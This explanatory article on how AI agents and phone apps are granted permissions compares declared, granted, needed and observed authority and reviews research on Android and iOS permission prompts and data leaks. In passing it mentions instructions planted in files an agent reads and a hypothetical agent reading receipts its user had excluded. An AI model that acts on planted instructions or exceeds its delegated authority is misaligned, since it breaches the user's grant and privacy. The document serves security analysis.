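# Declared purpose and observed behavior in AI agents that act under permissions

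## What does it mean to permit an AI agent to act for a purpose?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing and carrying out operations, such as opening files, searching the web, sending email and running commands. Its user allows some of these operations and forbids others, just as a phone's owner might let a map app see the phone's location but not the address book. The add-on packages that extend an agent come with short statements of their purpose. Computer security includes the question of whether agents and their add-ons keep to those statements and to the task the user set. The field borrows much of its vocabulary from work on shared computers in the 1970s and from later research on phone apps.

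### Agents, tools and skills

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, which "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program around the model, called the runtime, sends it the user's request, any stored notes about the user and a description of each available tool, all as text. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a step limit. The model has no direct access to files and can act on the outside world only through tools.

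A tool is a typed operation such as reading a file or sending an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that servers use to offer tools to agents. MCP's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that fixes the arguments it accepts. One example, get_weather, has a one-line description and takes a single argument, a city name or zip code. The model reads the description and can call the tool whenever it seems useful. A server may add annotations about how a tool behaves, but the software on the agent's side must treat these as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The format does not ensure that a tool's description matches its code.

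A skill is a larger unit, a reusable package that an agent loads for a kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published format, defines a skill as a folder with one required file. That file opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in free prose. The folder may also hold scripts. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills, around a hundred tokens (short pieces of text) per skill. It loads the instructions after deciding that a skill fits the request, and the scripts only when it needs them. The description therefore informs both the user's decision to install the skill and the model's decision to use it.

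### Permissions and least privilege

A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading a particular folder. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish it from authority, the whole range of resources that a person or program may reach and effects it may produce. A user who sets an agent to work delegates part of their own authority to it, which Zhou and Zhang call a grant. They use "approval" only for an explicit yes to a sensitive step or to a wider grant. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may still lack permission to send it anywhere.

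The developer of an Android app lists the permissions it requests in a manifest, a file that the operating system reads and enforces. The Agent Skills format has no real equivalent. The closest is an optional, experimental field called allowed-tools. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent can use the tools listed in this field without asking the user for permission. Every other tool stays available under the user's general settings, so the field does not limit which tools the agent can use.

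The user or the user's organization sets the limits by writing rules that allow particular tools and commands, deny them, or make Claude Code ask first. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. An instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

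*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) addresses how much permission to grant with the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper argues that this limits the damage a program can do when it fails and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. It compares the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

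Practice falls well short of this principle. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. The principle also depends heavily on what "the job" is. A payroll program has the same job every month, so an administrator can work out once what it needs, but an agent's job is whatever its user has just asked for.

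### Declared, granted, needed and observed

Suppose a skill totals receipts. According to its description, it reads the user's receipts folder and writes a report. The user installs it in an agent that has access to the whole home folder and the network. The receipts folder has twelve subfolders, one for each month. When the user asks for June's total, the agent runs the skill's script, which opens all twelve subfolders, discards everything without a June date, adds up the rest and writes the report. The script then sends a usage record, with the number of files it read and the time it took, to the developer's server. The script also contains a backup routine that uploads the receipts, but only if the user has switched on a setting, and this user has not.

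Five sets describe the case. The members of each are operations on resources, the same unit in which Parkinson and colleagues define a permission.

- **D**, the declared scope, is what the skill's description lists.
- **G**, the granted authority, is what the system in fact allows.
- **N**, the needed authority, is the least with which the agent can complete the present task.
- **B**, the observed behavior, is what happened in a recorded run. Dynamic analysis, which records a program as it runs, produces B.
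- **P** is everything the code could do on some run or other. Static analysis, which examines code and text without running them, estimates P.

| Operation | D | G | N | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read June's receipts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read the other eleven months | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Write the report | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Send the usage record | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
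| Upload the receipts as a backup | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Read or change the rest of the home folder | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Contact any other address | – | yes | – | – | – |

The over-privilege is G − N, the operations in G that are not in N. It includes the other eleven months, the rest of the home folder and the entire network. It exists before the agent does anything, and would exist even if the script were flawless. It matters because a bug, or a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent reads, could trigger these operations.

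The undeclared behavior, B − D, is the sending of the usage record. The excess behavior, B − N, includes both that and the reading of the other eleven months. Someone who compared the run with the skill's description would find nothing wrong with the reading, since the description covers the whole receipts folder. But a request about June gave no reason to open November. The developer may have had no motive beyond convenience, because a script that reads everything and filters afterwards is easier to write. Conversely, if the script had to save a temporary file to read a scanned receipt, that operation would be needed but undeclared.

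B − G is empty because every operation fell within the grant, so the permission system had nothing to block. P − B contains the backup upload, which didn't happen in this run and so couldn't appear in any recording of it. Static analysis could find the upload, but it also finds routines that no user ever triggers and can miss code that a script downloads later.

P is also easy to confuse with permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is technically able to do, the role someone has assigned to it, and the ceiling on its authority declared by the person it works for. On this account, neither the ability nor the role raises the ceiling. For example, a research agent may be able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker even though it is not authorized to place one.

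Of the five sets, N is the hardest to determine. Someone wrote D and G down, and a log can supply B, but N is a judgment about what a task needs. Suppose the June receipts are photographs. The agent could read the amounts with software on the user's computer or send the pictures to a hosted service, and only the second plan needs the network. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about an assistant that prepares a report from company records. They note that different ways of reaching one goal need different authority, and that permission for one need not cover another. Sometimes one plan needs the network and the other needs permission to install a program. Neither set of permissions then contains the other, so someone has to rank the two risks before deciding which set is the least.

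A task can also require data that the user has not authorized the agent to read. If the user had added that the agent should leave the pharmacy receipts alone, the agent would still need them to calculate a complete total for June. An agent that read them anyway would finish the task but overreach, which means taking an action that the user's task did not authorize. Zhou and Zhang warn that success at a task does not establish that the agent stayed within the authority its user delegated.

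The sets also leave out purpose. According to the skill's description, the script reads the receipts to total them, but a log of file operations would look the same if it read them to build a profile of the user's spending. Rules about operations and resources cannot tell these cases apart, and an observer has to infer the purpose from what happens to the data afterwards. In practice, then, a user who permits an agent to act for a purpose grants operations that would also serve other purposes, and relies on something other than the grant to keep the agent to the intended one.

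### Two meanings of "over-privilege"

Studies of Android apps use "over-privilege" for permissions that an app requests but its code does not use. Stowaway, an early analysis tool, looked for such permissions. Some studies of agents apply the word to the actions an agent takes. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it or the task does not need it. Parkinson and colleagues use the older sense when they describe workflows as over-privileged, but they also describe an agent picking an "over-privileged tool" when a weaker one would be enough.

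The same software can be over-privileged in one sense and not in the other. Suppose the receipt skill were an app with one permission for files and one for the network. Its code uses both, the second only to send a usage record that nobody asked for, so the app has no over-privilege on the Android measure. On the measure based on actions, it has two instances, the eleven extra months and the usage record. Percentages of over-privileged apps and over-privileged skills therefore cannot be compared without checking the definitions. It is clearest to use "over-privilege" for G − N, whether or not the surplus is ever used, and "excess behavior" for B − N.

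### What changes when the program is an agent

The developers of a phone app decide in advance which operations it can perform and in what circumstances. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional software has its call graph (the map of which parts of a program invoke which others) fixed in code, whereas an agent assembles its sequence of steps during the task, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has come across. A skill describes how to reach a goal and the model picks the tool calls, so the same skill can lead to different calls with a different model, task or surrounding text. Pirch and colleagues note that people commonly mistake a skill for an exact workflow.

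This weakens any estimate of P. For an app, P depends mostly on the code. For the receipt skill, an analyst who read the script would still not know what the agent might do with its own file tools after reading the skill's instructions, or a receipt in which someone had planted an instruction. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that permissions are harder to get right for agents than for earlier software because agents cannot keep instructions apart from data, do not behave the same way twice, and can do an open-ended range of things. Agents can also find new tools and other agents while they work, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes from this that authorization methods that assume a predefined set of states are impractical for them. Phone apps also update themselves and load content from the network, so they differ from agents only in degree, though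 the difference is large.

An agent's purpose also changes from one request to the next. A flashlight app's purpose stays the same, so a reviewer can decide once whether it needs the address book. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. If the user signs in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. A token limited to those tools and that repository would be enough for this request, but not for a later request to repair a broken build, which requires changing code. Standing permission that covers everything the user might ask therefore gives the assistant more access than almost any single request needs, while narrower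 permission makes it stop for approval whenever the work changes.

N can grow during a request. Zhou and Zhang observe that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent learns what it needs only by looking. Suppose the agent totaling June finds that a hotel bill is missing from the folder and that the hotel sent it by email. An accurate total now requires access to the user's inbox, which the user was not thinking about when making the request. Someone or something has to decide whether the request covers opening the mail, and the description of a receipts skill doesn't help them decide.

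## Why did permission prompts on phones fail their users?

Phone makers faced a simpler version of this problem and left users to judge whether an app's purpose justified access to the camera or the address book. In early versions of Android, when a user tapped the button to install an app, the Android Market, Google's app store at the time, listed the permissions from the developer's manifest. The user could accept all of them or give up the app. The screen had no cancel button, as Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) note in *A Conundrum of Permissions*, so anyone who disliked the list had to leave with the phone's back or home key. Google did not vet apps before they entered the store, so users had little else to go on except reviews and word of mouth.

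Apple's iOS instead prompted users when a running app first needed a resource. In 2012 it did this for only two permissions, location and notifications, whereas Android's install screen could show any of 124, according to *How To Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012).

### What users noticed and understood

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the install screen with a survey and a laboratory study. They recruited survey respondents through advertisements inside Android apps in September 2011 and collected 308 valid responses. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% of respondents included permissions. Each respondent then saw three permission warnings, drawn at random from a set of eleven, and chose what they thought each one would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, 8 (just under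 3%) got all three right.

That figure counts an answer as correct only if the respondent chose every right option and no wrong one. By this standard, 21% of the answers were correct, but 53% contained at least one right option. Many people knew roughly what a warning was about but misjudged how much the permission allowed.

In the laboratory study, a month later, the researchers met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. They excluded one novice, who had never installed an app without help, from the attention count. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten had never noticed it. Four out of 24 is 17%, which matches the survey, but the match is partly luck because the margin of error in a group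 this small runs from 5% to 37%. Better wording could not have helped the ten who had never noticed the list.

Even so, the prompts were poorly worded. Kelley and colleagues asked 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle to explain ten permissions as if to a less technical friend or relative. Nearly all understood that "read contact data" meant the address book. Few could explain "act as an account authenticator", and one participant said it "freaks me out". With "read phone state and identity", most guessed that an app could tell when they were on a call but did not realize that it could also read the phone's unique ID, which many advertising packages required.

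In the survey by Felt and colleagues, the large category headings above the permissions caused many of the errors. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only slightly more, 35%, knew that it let the app make calls.

Even with better labels, users would have been unable to tell what an app could *not* do. The researchers asked each laboratory participant whether a familiar app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app lacked the permission, 11 thought it could send messages anyway, some because it had Internet access. To rule this out, they would have had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts, among more than a hundred others. They could not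 work out G, the granted authority, from the screen meant to show it.

The labels also named resources but not the risks. A user who reads "full Internet access" doesn't learn what the app might send or to whom. For some permissions, users could tap the label to open a box describing the danger, but the researchers saw nobody read one. More text might not have helped much. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg added a written warning to the requests and found that they were still ineffective, while an app's download count strongly affected whether people installed it.

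### Repetition and timing

Some users used to read the permissions but had given up. Ten laboratory participants knew about the list but skipped it, and three of them volunteered that they used to look at it. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it. About 90% of apps came with a permission warning at the time, so the warning did little to help users tell a suspicious app from an ordinary one.

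Psychologists call this decline in attention "habituation." A few people's recollections are weak evidence for it, but research on other software supports the same conclusion. *How To Ask For Permission* cites a study by Motiee and colleagues of the Windows prompts that request administrator rights, in which most participants approved illegitimate prompts while busy with other tasks. The slides for that paper give the figure as 95%. Habituation also carries over between screens that look alike. People learn to click past software license agreements, and two of the laboratory participants who had never read the Android permissions thought the screen contained legal terms.

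The paper explains such behavior with a model of how people answer closed questions. People who are *optimizing* read the question, recall what is relevant and decide, while people who are *satisficing* follow a simple rule, which often means pressing whichever button lets them carry on. Interruptions encourage satisficing because the user's mind is on something else. The install screen interrupted people who had already compared several apps and chosen one.

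Privacy information seems to work better when people see it earlier, while they are still choosing an app. Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication*, gave 60 people tablets with a working copy of Google's store that rated each app's privacy from one padlock (worst) to five (best). The privacy ratings of the games and photo apps they chose differed significantly from those of the apps popular in the real store, and the paper reports that choices became more cautious overall. For flashlight apps, nearly all of which had five padlocks, the choices matched the real store's. The study compared participants with the store's general public, not with a randomly assigned control group, so it only moderately supports the idea that people use a simple signal at this stage.

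*How To Ask For Permission* proposed to interrupt people less. Its authors drew up 83 permissions from several platforms and sorted them by the least intrusive method that would work:

- **Automatic grant, 55%.** The system allows actions that are merely annoying or easy to undo, such as changing the wallpaper, and shows the user which app was responsible.
- **Trusted interface, 23%.** The operating system supplies a control that is part of the task. When the user picks two albums in the system's photo chooser, for example, the app receives those albums and no others.
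- **Runtime prompt, 16%.** The system interrupts the user to ask.
- **Install-time warning, 6%.** This covers actions that must work when the user cannot respond, such as erasing the messages on a stolen phone.

Based on a check of 20 popular iPhone apps, the scheme would produce an estimated average of one prompt for every four apps. The study did not test it on users.

### What changed when Android asked at runtime

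Android 6.0, released in 2015, replaced the install screen with runtime prompts, so a user could now refuse one permission and keep the app. The timing also improved when developers waited to ask until the user opened a feature that needed the permission, but an app could still ask for everything when it first started.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. An app on the participants' own phones recorded their permission decisions and, soon after many of those decisions, asked for their reasons. Participants allowed 84% of 2,676 requests. For 68% of the surveyed grants, they said they wanted to use a feature that required the permission. For 41% of the refusals, they thought the app shouldn't need the permission, and for 40% they expected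 the app to work without it.

These are judgments about what authority is needed, and they suggest that asking at the moment of use helped people make them. Participants gave "I wanted the permission screen to go away" as a reason for only 10% of grants and 13% of refusals. These figures probably understate how often people responded out of habit, since people may not notice when they click without thinking, and a survey that keeps asking for reasons may make them think harder.

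Right after allowing access, participants said in 10% of cases that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked about permissions that apps on the participants' phones already held, and described the access concretely. For example, they asked how participants would feel about the app being able to see their pictures, rather than mentioning "storage". Participants were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. The two figures cover different sets of decisions, some made before the study began, so they do not show that people changed their minds. Bonné and colleagues suggest that some participants had not understood what a permission covered until someone spelled it out. If so, the wording of runtime prompts, like that of the install screen, did not make the consequences of allowing access clear.

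### Whether a stated reason helps

iOS lets developers address this inside the prompt with a purpose string, a short statement of why the app needs access. Apple checks these strings when it reviews apps and tells developers to make them clear and specific. A purpose string is a small declaration of scope, so its effect on users bears on whether declarations can inform consent at all.

In 2014, Tan and colleagues tested purpose strings, the reasons developers give for permission requests, in an online experiment with 772 smartphone users and requests for six kinds of resource. According to the summary in *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), users were more likely to approve a request that included a reason, whatever the reason was. On that evidence, a developer could gain approval with a sentence that told the user almost nothing.

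Berke and Johnson, both at Google, revisited the question with 2,579 Android users in the United States. Each participant saw images of location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, and chose a response. Some requests included no reason, while others included an informative one, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. The researchers found no effect from any of these reasons. For the wallpaper app, 41% of participants refused when they saw no reason, 44% when the reason was either informative or empty, and 42% when it mentioned advertising.

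Only 32% of participants could correctly identify the last reason they were shown, which suggests that most had not read it or had forgotten it immediately. But the reasons made no detectable difference among that 32% either. The kind of app did matter. Refusals fell from 43% for the wallpaper app to 17% for the news app and 2% for the ride-sharing app. Participants seem to have relied on their own idea of what such an app needs, which the developer's stated reason did not change.

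A study of more than 9,500 popular Android apps, led by Elbitar, reached a different conclusion. According to CISPA, a German research center for information security, the study found that specific explanations get more approval than vague ones because people feel better informed and more in control. The three results are hard to reconcile. Tan and colleagues did their research when purpose strings were new, and Berke and Johnson's participants made hypothetical choices with none of their own data at stake. It is therefore unsettled whether an empty reason still raises approval, though the largest recent experiment found that it does not.

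None of this research shows that users can detect a false reason. *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) reports the same experiment and a survey of 323 Android developers. Most of the developers supported requiring apps to give a reason for requesting location, but many worried that other apps would give dishonest reasons. In the experiment, reasons that did not mention advertising could improve people's opinion of Android without changing what they allowed.

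### One answer for every later use

An ordinary runtime permission remains in effect after the task for which the user granted it. Someone who lets a shopping app use their location to find the nearest branch also lets it use their location on later visits, for purposes that no prompt will mention. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined the instructions for an advertising library from the company InMobi, which developers build into their apps. According to those instructions, the library automatically forwards location signals when they are available, unless the developer turns this off. Permission given to find the nearest branch can therefore also let an advertising company receive the user's location.

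Users can withdraw a permission in the phone's settings, but in the study by Bonné and colleagues, they made only 5% of their decisions there and the other 95% through prompts. Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid surveyed 309 phone users for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), and most believed that granting a permission was their own choice and responsibility.

Since 2019, Apple and Google have mostly worked on how much a permission grant covers and how long it lasts. The table shows which causes of failure each redesign addressed.

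| Redesign | Removed or reduced | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime prompts (Android, 2015) | All-or-nothing choice; poor timing, if the developer waits for the right moment | Habituation; unclear terms; hidden consequences; one answer for all later uses |
| Approximate location (iOS 2020, Android 2021) | All-or-nothing choice within the location permission | Hidden consequences; one answer for all later uses |
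| One-time grants | One answer for all later uses | Hidden consequences; habituation, which more frequent prompts may worsen |
| Automatic resets for unused apps (Android, 2020) | Old grants to forgotten apps | Every grant to an app in regular use |
| Camera and microphone indicators (iOS 2020, Android 2021) | Invisible access | What happens to the recording afterwards |
| Location button (Android 17, 2026) | Habituation, poor timing and lasting grants, for one-time precise location | Hidden consequences; all other permissions |

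Approximate location is the best tested of the later changes. Among Berke and Johnson's participants who allowed access, 91% chose precise location for the ride-sharing app and 71% chose approximate location for the news app. Most people could match how much location they shared to the app's task when the screen showed two understandable options side by side. The experiment did not test the iOS design, which puts the same choice behind a small toggle in the corner of the map.

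One-time grants show that two of the remedies conflict. A shorter grant leaves the app with less authority it doesn't need, but the user sees the prompt again sooner. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warn in *Android Permissions Remystified* that frequent requests in harmless situations can lead users to approve everything.

The location button avoids this conflict because it needs no prompt for each use. An app displays a system button, and tapping it gives the app precise location until the session ends. Google's *Minimum Scope*, a policy page for developers, requires apps built for Android 17 to use the button for one-time uses, such as finding a cash machine. Google expected to start enforcing this in late October 2026. A developer who wants lasting access to precise location must explain to Google why the button or approximate location would not be enough.

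The button is similar to the trusted interface that *How To Ask For Permission* recommended fourteen years earlier. The same idea underlies *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, which investigates whether a tap in an app can count as evidence that the user authorized the access that follows. This works only when the user taps something, so an app that reads the user's location in the background, for example to send a reminder near a shop, still needs permission in advance.

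### The case for keeping prompts

Prompts did stop some access. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, 49% of participants refused at least one request within six weeks. With an install-time list, they could have refused only by giving up the app. In Berke and Johnson's study, the wallpaper app had little use for location, and 43% of participants rightly refused it, but the other 57% allowed it, so the prompt did not protect most participants in the clearest of the three cases.

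Users' accounts of how often they refuse are less reliable. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of the 25 laboratory participants could give details of such a case. Two of those five explained permissions very badly when asked, so some refusals probably came from misunderstanding. Momenzadeh and colleagues found a wider gap. About 80% of their participants said they had turned down an app over its permissions, yet in the experiment they checked permissions before only 7% of installations, and someone then backed out only once.

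Felt and colleagues suggest that a few experts who write critical reviews could be enough to warn other users. One in five of the laboratory participants both paid some attention to permissions and understood them fairly well, and six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. But experts can only warn about misuse they can detect, and at the time Android gave them no way to check what an app did with its permissions.

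Prompts may also influence developers, who risk a refusal or the loss of a customer when they request a permission that looks unnecessary. In the six-week study, 15% of participants removed an app at least once partly because of its permissions. Bonné and colleagues calculate that the same rate across all Android devices would mean tens of millions of removals, and argue that this should make developers more cautious about requesting permissions. They did not measure whether any developer dropped a request as a result.

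Such pressure works only on requests that developers understand and can do without. Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid also interviewed 19 developers. Some had asked for several permissions because they were unsure what each one covered or because a third-party library required them. Other developers have a financial reason to keep asking, since advertisements shown with location data typically earn more, according to InMobi's instructions for developers.

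## How far did phone apps depart from what they declared?

Research on prompts examines whether users understood what an app declared. Other researchers, many of them working between 2010 and 2014, checked whether the declarations were accurate. An Android app's manifest listed the permissions the app requested, and its app store page described in prose what it did. More recently, the stores have also required a form listing the data the app collects. The rate of mismatch depends heavily on which of these declarations a study examined and what it compared them with.

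### Permissions that apps requested but did not use

The easiest mismatch to measure is a permission that an app requests but never needs. Felt, Chin and colleagues built Stowaway, a static analysis tool that finds such permissions (*Android Permissions Demystified*, 2011).

The tool had to know which operations require which permission, and no complete list existed. Android had no central policy on the matter. Its permission checks were scattered through the system's code, and its documentation gave the requirements for only 78 methods (operations that an app can call). Felt and colleagues therefore worked out the rules by experiment:

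1. They modified Android 2.2 so that it logged every permission check.
2. They ran Randoop, a program that calls methods in varying sequences and reuses the results as inputs to further calls. It successfully ran 60% of Android's 16,732 methods.
3. They wrote a second test generator for methods that need particular inputs or a particular order, and edited its tests by hand where necessary. This raised coverage to 85% overall, and to nearly 100% in the parts of the system where they had seen any permission check.
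4. They ran the tests for each protected method with and without the permission. If a call failed without it and succeeded with it, they knew that the entry was right.

The finished map contained 1,259 methods that check a permission, sixteen times the 78 listed in the documentation. It differed from the documentation on 6 of those 78.

Stowaway disassembles an app's compiled code, collects the system operations in it and looks up the permissions they need. It then subtracts these from the permissions in the manifest. In the notation of the receipt example, the remainder is G − P, the authority the system grants minus everything the code could do.

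Felt and colleagues applied Stowaway to 940 apps downloaded in October 2010. They checked 40 of the apps by hand and found that 3 of the 42 unnecessary permissions Stowaway had reported in them were errors. Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 36%, as requesting unnecessary permissions. (The paper's own breakdown adds up to 316, or 35%.)

Over-privileged apps usually had few unneeded permissions. Among those that Stowaway could analyze fully, 56% had only one and 94% had four or fewer. The most common was permission to see the state of the network connection, which is fairly harmless, but 6% of the over-privileged apps requested camera access they didn't need.

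Felt and colleagues traced many of the surplus permissions to developers' confusion. An app can use the phone's own camera app to take a photograph, in which case only the camera app needs permission to use the camera. Of the apps that requested camera permission unnecessarily, 81% took photographs this way. Developers also confused permissions with similar names. Android had separate permissions for viewing the state of the network and of the Wi-Fi connection, and 71% of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission unnecessarily did need the network permission.

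Other developers seem to have followed bad or outdated advice. The third-highest Google result for one Wi-Fi system message wrongly stated that apps needed a permission to receive it. About 8% of the over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Google had retired in 2008. Another 9% requested permissions that Android reserves for software from the phone's manufacturer and silently refuses to other apps. Such requests are good evidence of error because developers gain nothing from them.

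Some developers may have deliberately requested more permissions than their apps needed. Phones did not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version, so developers had a reason to request permissions early. The paper raises this possibility but does not measure it.

In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto published PScout, which built the same kind of map by static analysis of Android's source code, so it could process several versions of the system. Felt and colleagues note that static analysis can include checks that never occur and can miss those written in other programming languages. Testing records only checks that really happen, but it misses any that it fails to reach.

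### Where the data went

Stowaway can show that an app uses its location permission, but not where the location data goes. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) modified Android to follow private data through a running app. It uses taint tracking, which labels data at its source. For example, when an app reads the phone's coordinates, TaintDroid labels them "location". If the app rounds the latitude, inserts it into a longer text and saves the text in a file, the rounded number, the text and the file all inherit the label. When labeled data reaches the network connection, TaintDroid logs the label, the app and the destination.

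The method works even when the data can't be recognized in the outgoing message. Four of the apps sent location in a binary format, which a search of the traffic for coordinates would have missed. The tracking slowed a demanding computation by 14%, but the researchers noticed almost no delay in ordinary use.

The researchers randomly selected 30 apps from 358 popular ones that had Internet access and access to location, the camera or the microphone. In May 2010, they used all 30 by hand for a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections that carried private data. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate because they came from Google's map service, which needs a location to supply a map.

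The other 68 came from 20 apps. Fifteen of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes when no advertisement was on the screen. Only two of the fifteen displayed a license agreement when first opened, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Seven apps sent their developers the phone's unique ID without disclosing it. Two sent the phone number and the SIM card's serial number, one of them immediately after installation, before the user had opened it.

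The apps had the permissions they needed for all of this, so an analysis of unused permissions would have found nothing wrong. The journal version of *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) reports that a repeat of the study in 2012 found potential misuse in a similar fraction of apps. That fraction, two-thirds, does not apply to Android apps in general, because the researchers chose only from apps that had both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. About a third of the popular apps they surveyed met that condition.

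### The same question on the iPhone

iPhone apps of that period had no manifest. Apple relied on its agreement with developers, which prohibited sending users' data without their consent, and on a review of each app before publication. Egele, Kruegel and colleagues, in *PiOS*, a paper from 2011, tested how well this worked on 1,407 apps. Of these, 825 were free apps from Apple's store. The other 582 came from Cydia, an unofficial store with no review process, for phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions.

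PiOS analyzes apps without running them. It first reconstructs the order in which the parts of a program can run. This is difficult because iPhone apps make most of their internal calls through a single function, which hides what runs next, but PiOS identified the target of 82% of roughly 4.2 million such calls. It then looks for a path from an operation that reads private data to one that sends data over the network, and checks whether the private data travels along it. PiOS counts any user interaction along the path as a request for consent, so its results probably understate how often apps send private data without asking.

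Most of the data flows PiOS found carried the phone's unique ID to advertising and tracking companies. These companies' code was in 656 of the apps, or 47%, although the paper prints 55%. Egele and colleagues excluded this code and examined what the developers had written themselves. In the developers' code, 205 apps had a possible route for private data to leave the phone, nearly always for the device ID. Five had one for the address book.

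One of the five was Gowalla, a social network. When a user wanted to invite friends, the app sent the company the names and email addresses of everyone in the address book before the user had selected anyone. Egele and colleagues installed the app and confirmed this by watching its traffic. They reported it to Apple, which told them to take their concerns to the developer. The other four cases were more innocent. Facebook's app, for example, clearly told users what it would do.

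Apps that Apple had reviewed did not seem to behave better than unreviewed ones. In the developers' own code, 21% of the apps from Apple's store had a possible route for sending out the device ID, compared with 4% of those from Cydia, which Apple did not review. Routes for more personal data were rare in both stores. The comparison is loose because the two stores offered different kinds of apps.

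### What each method misses

Static analysis covers parts of a program that a tester might never reach, and it scales to thousands of apps. But it estimates P, what the code could do, rather than what it does. Stowaway, for example, does not remove dead code, so it counts a permission as used even if the only routine that uses it is never called. PiOS found a possible route for data in 205 apps, but in six of them Egele and colleagues found no actual flow, even after extensive manual work.

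Static tools also miss real behavior. PiOS failed to confirm leaks in 27 further apps that did leak data, for instance because it could not follow the data through a storage structure. In a surveillance app sold to parents and employers, it detected the upload of photos and browsing history but not of text messages and email, because the app copied the databases holding them with a system command, which PiOS does not interpret.

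An app can also use reflection, which means assembling the name of an operation while it runs, so that a static tool can't find the name in the code. In the Stowaway study, 61% of the 900 apps used reflection, and Stowaway failed to identify some of these calls in 105 of them. It flagged 53% of those 105 as over-privileged, compared with 33% of the rest. Felt and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly real and partly error, since a tool that misses an app's use of a permission will report that permission as unnecessary.

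Code that arrives after installation causes the same problem. One of Stowaway's three false reports concerned an app that displayed a web page requesting the phone's location. The app needed the location permission, but the code that used it was on a web server, not in the package that Stowaway examined. A developer can deliberately hide code from this kind of check by having the app download it later.

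Dynamic analysis avoids these problems because it records what happened, including the actions of downloaded code. But it covers only the recorded run. The TaintDroid researchers spent three to four minutes on each app, too short to reveal an upload that happens once a week or only after a purchase. Some apps cannot run properly in a test. Felt and colleagues tried to confirm Stowaway's reports on 18 apps by running them but could do so for only 10, partly because some of the servers the apps relied on had moved or changed.

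TaintDroid has another gap that a dishonest developer could exploit. It tracks data that a program copies or calculates with, but not information that passes through the program's decisions. Suppose an app compares the first digit of the phone number with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stores a new 7 when the comparison with 7 succeeds. The new 7 has no label because the app didn't copy it from the phone number. By repeating this for every digit, the app could send out the whole number undetected. Enck and colleagues chose not to track such flows because tracking them would have produced false alarms and slowed the phone considerably.

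Finding no leak is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, especially in a dynamic test. The researchers confirmed every TaintDroid report against the recorded traffic, but without source code they could not count the leaks the tool missed. The Gowalla case suggests using static analysis to find a suspicious route, then having a person or program try to trigger it.

### Third-party libraries and undeclared purposes

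Developers build their apps partly from libraries, ready-made code from other companies that displays advertisements, counts users or draws maps. On Android and iOS, a library runs as part of the app and shares its permissions, so an advertising company can receive a location that the user shared for another purpose. Nothing on the screen shows the user that two companies will use the data.

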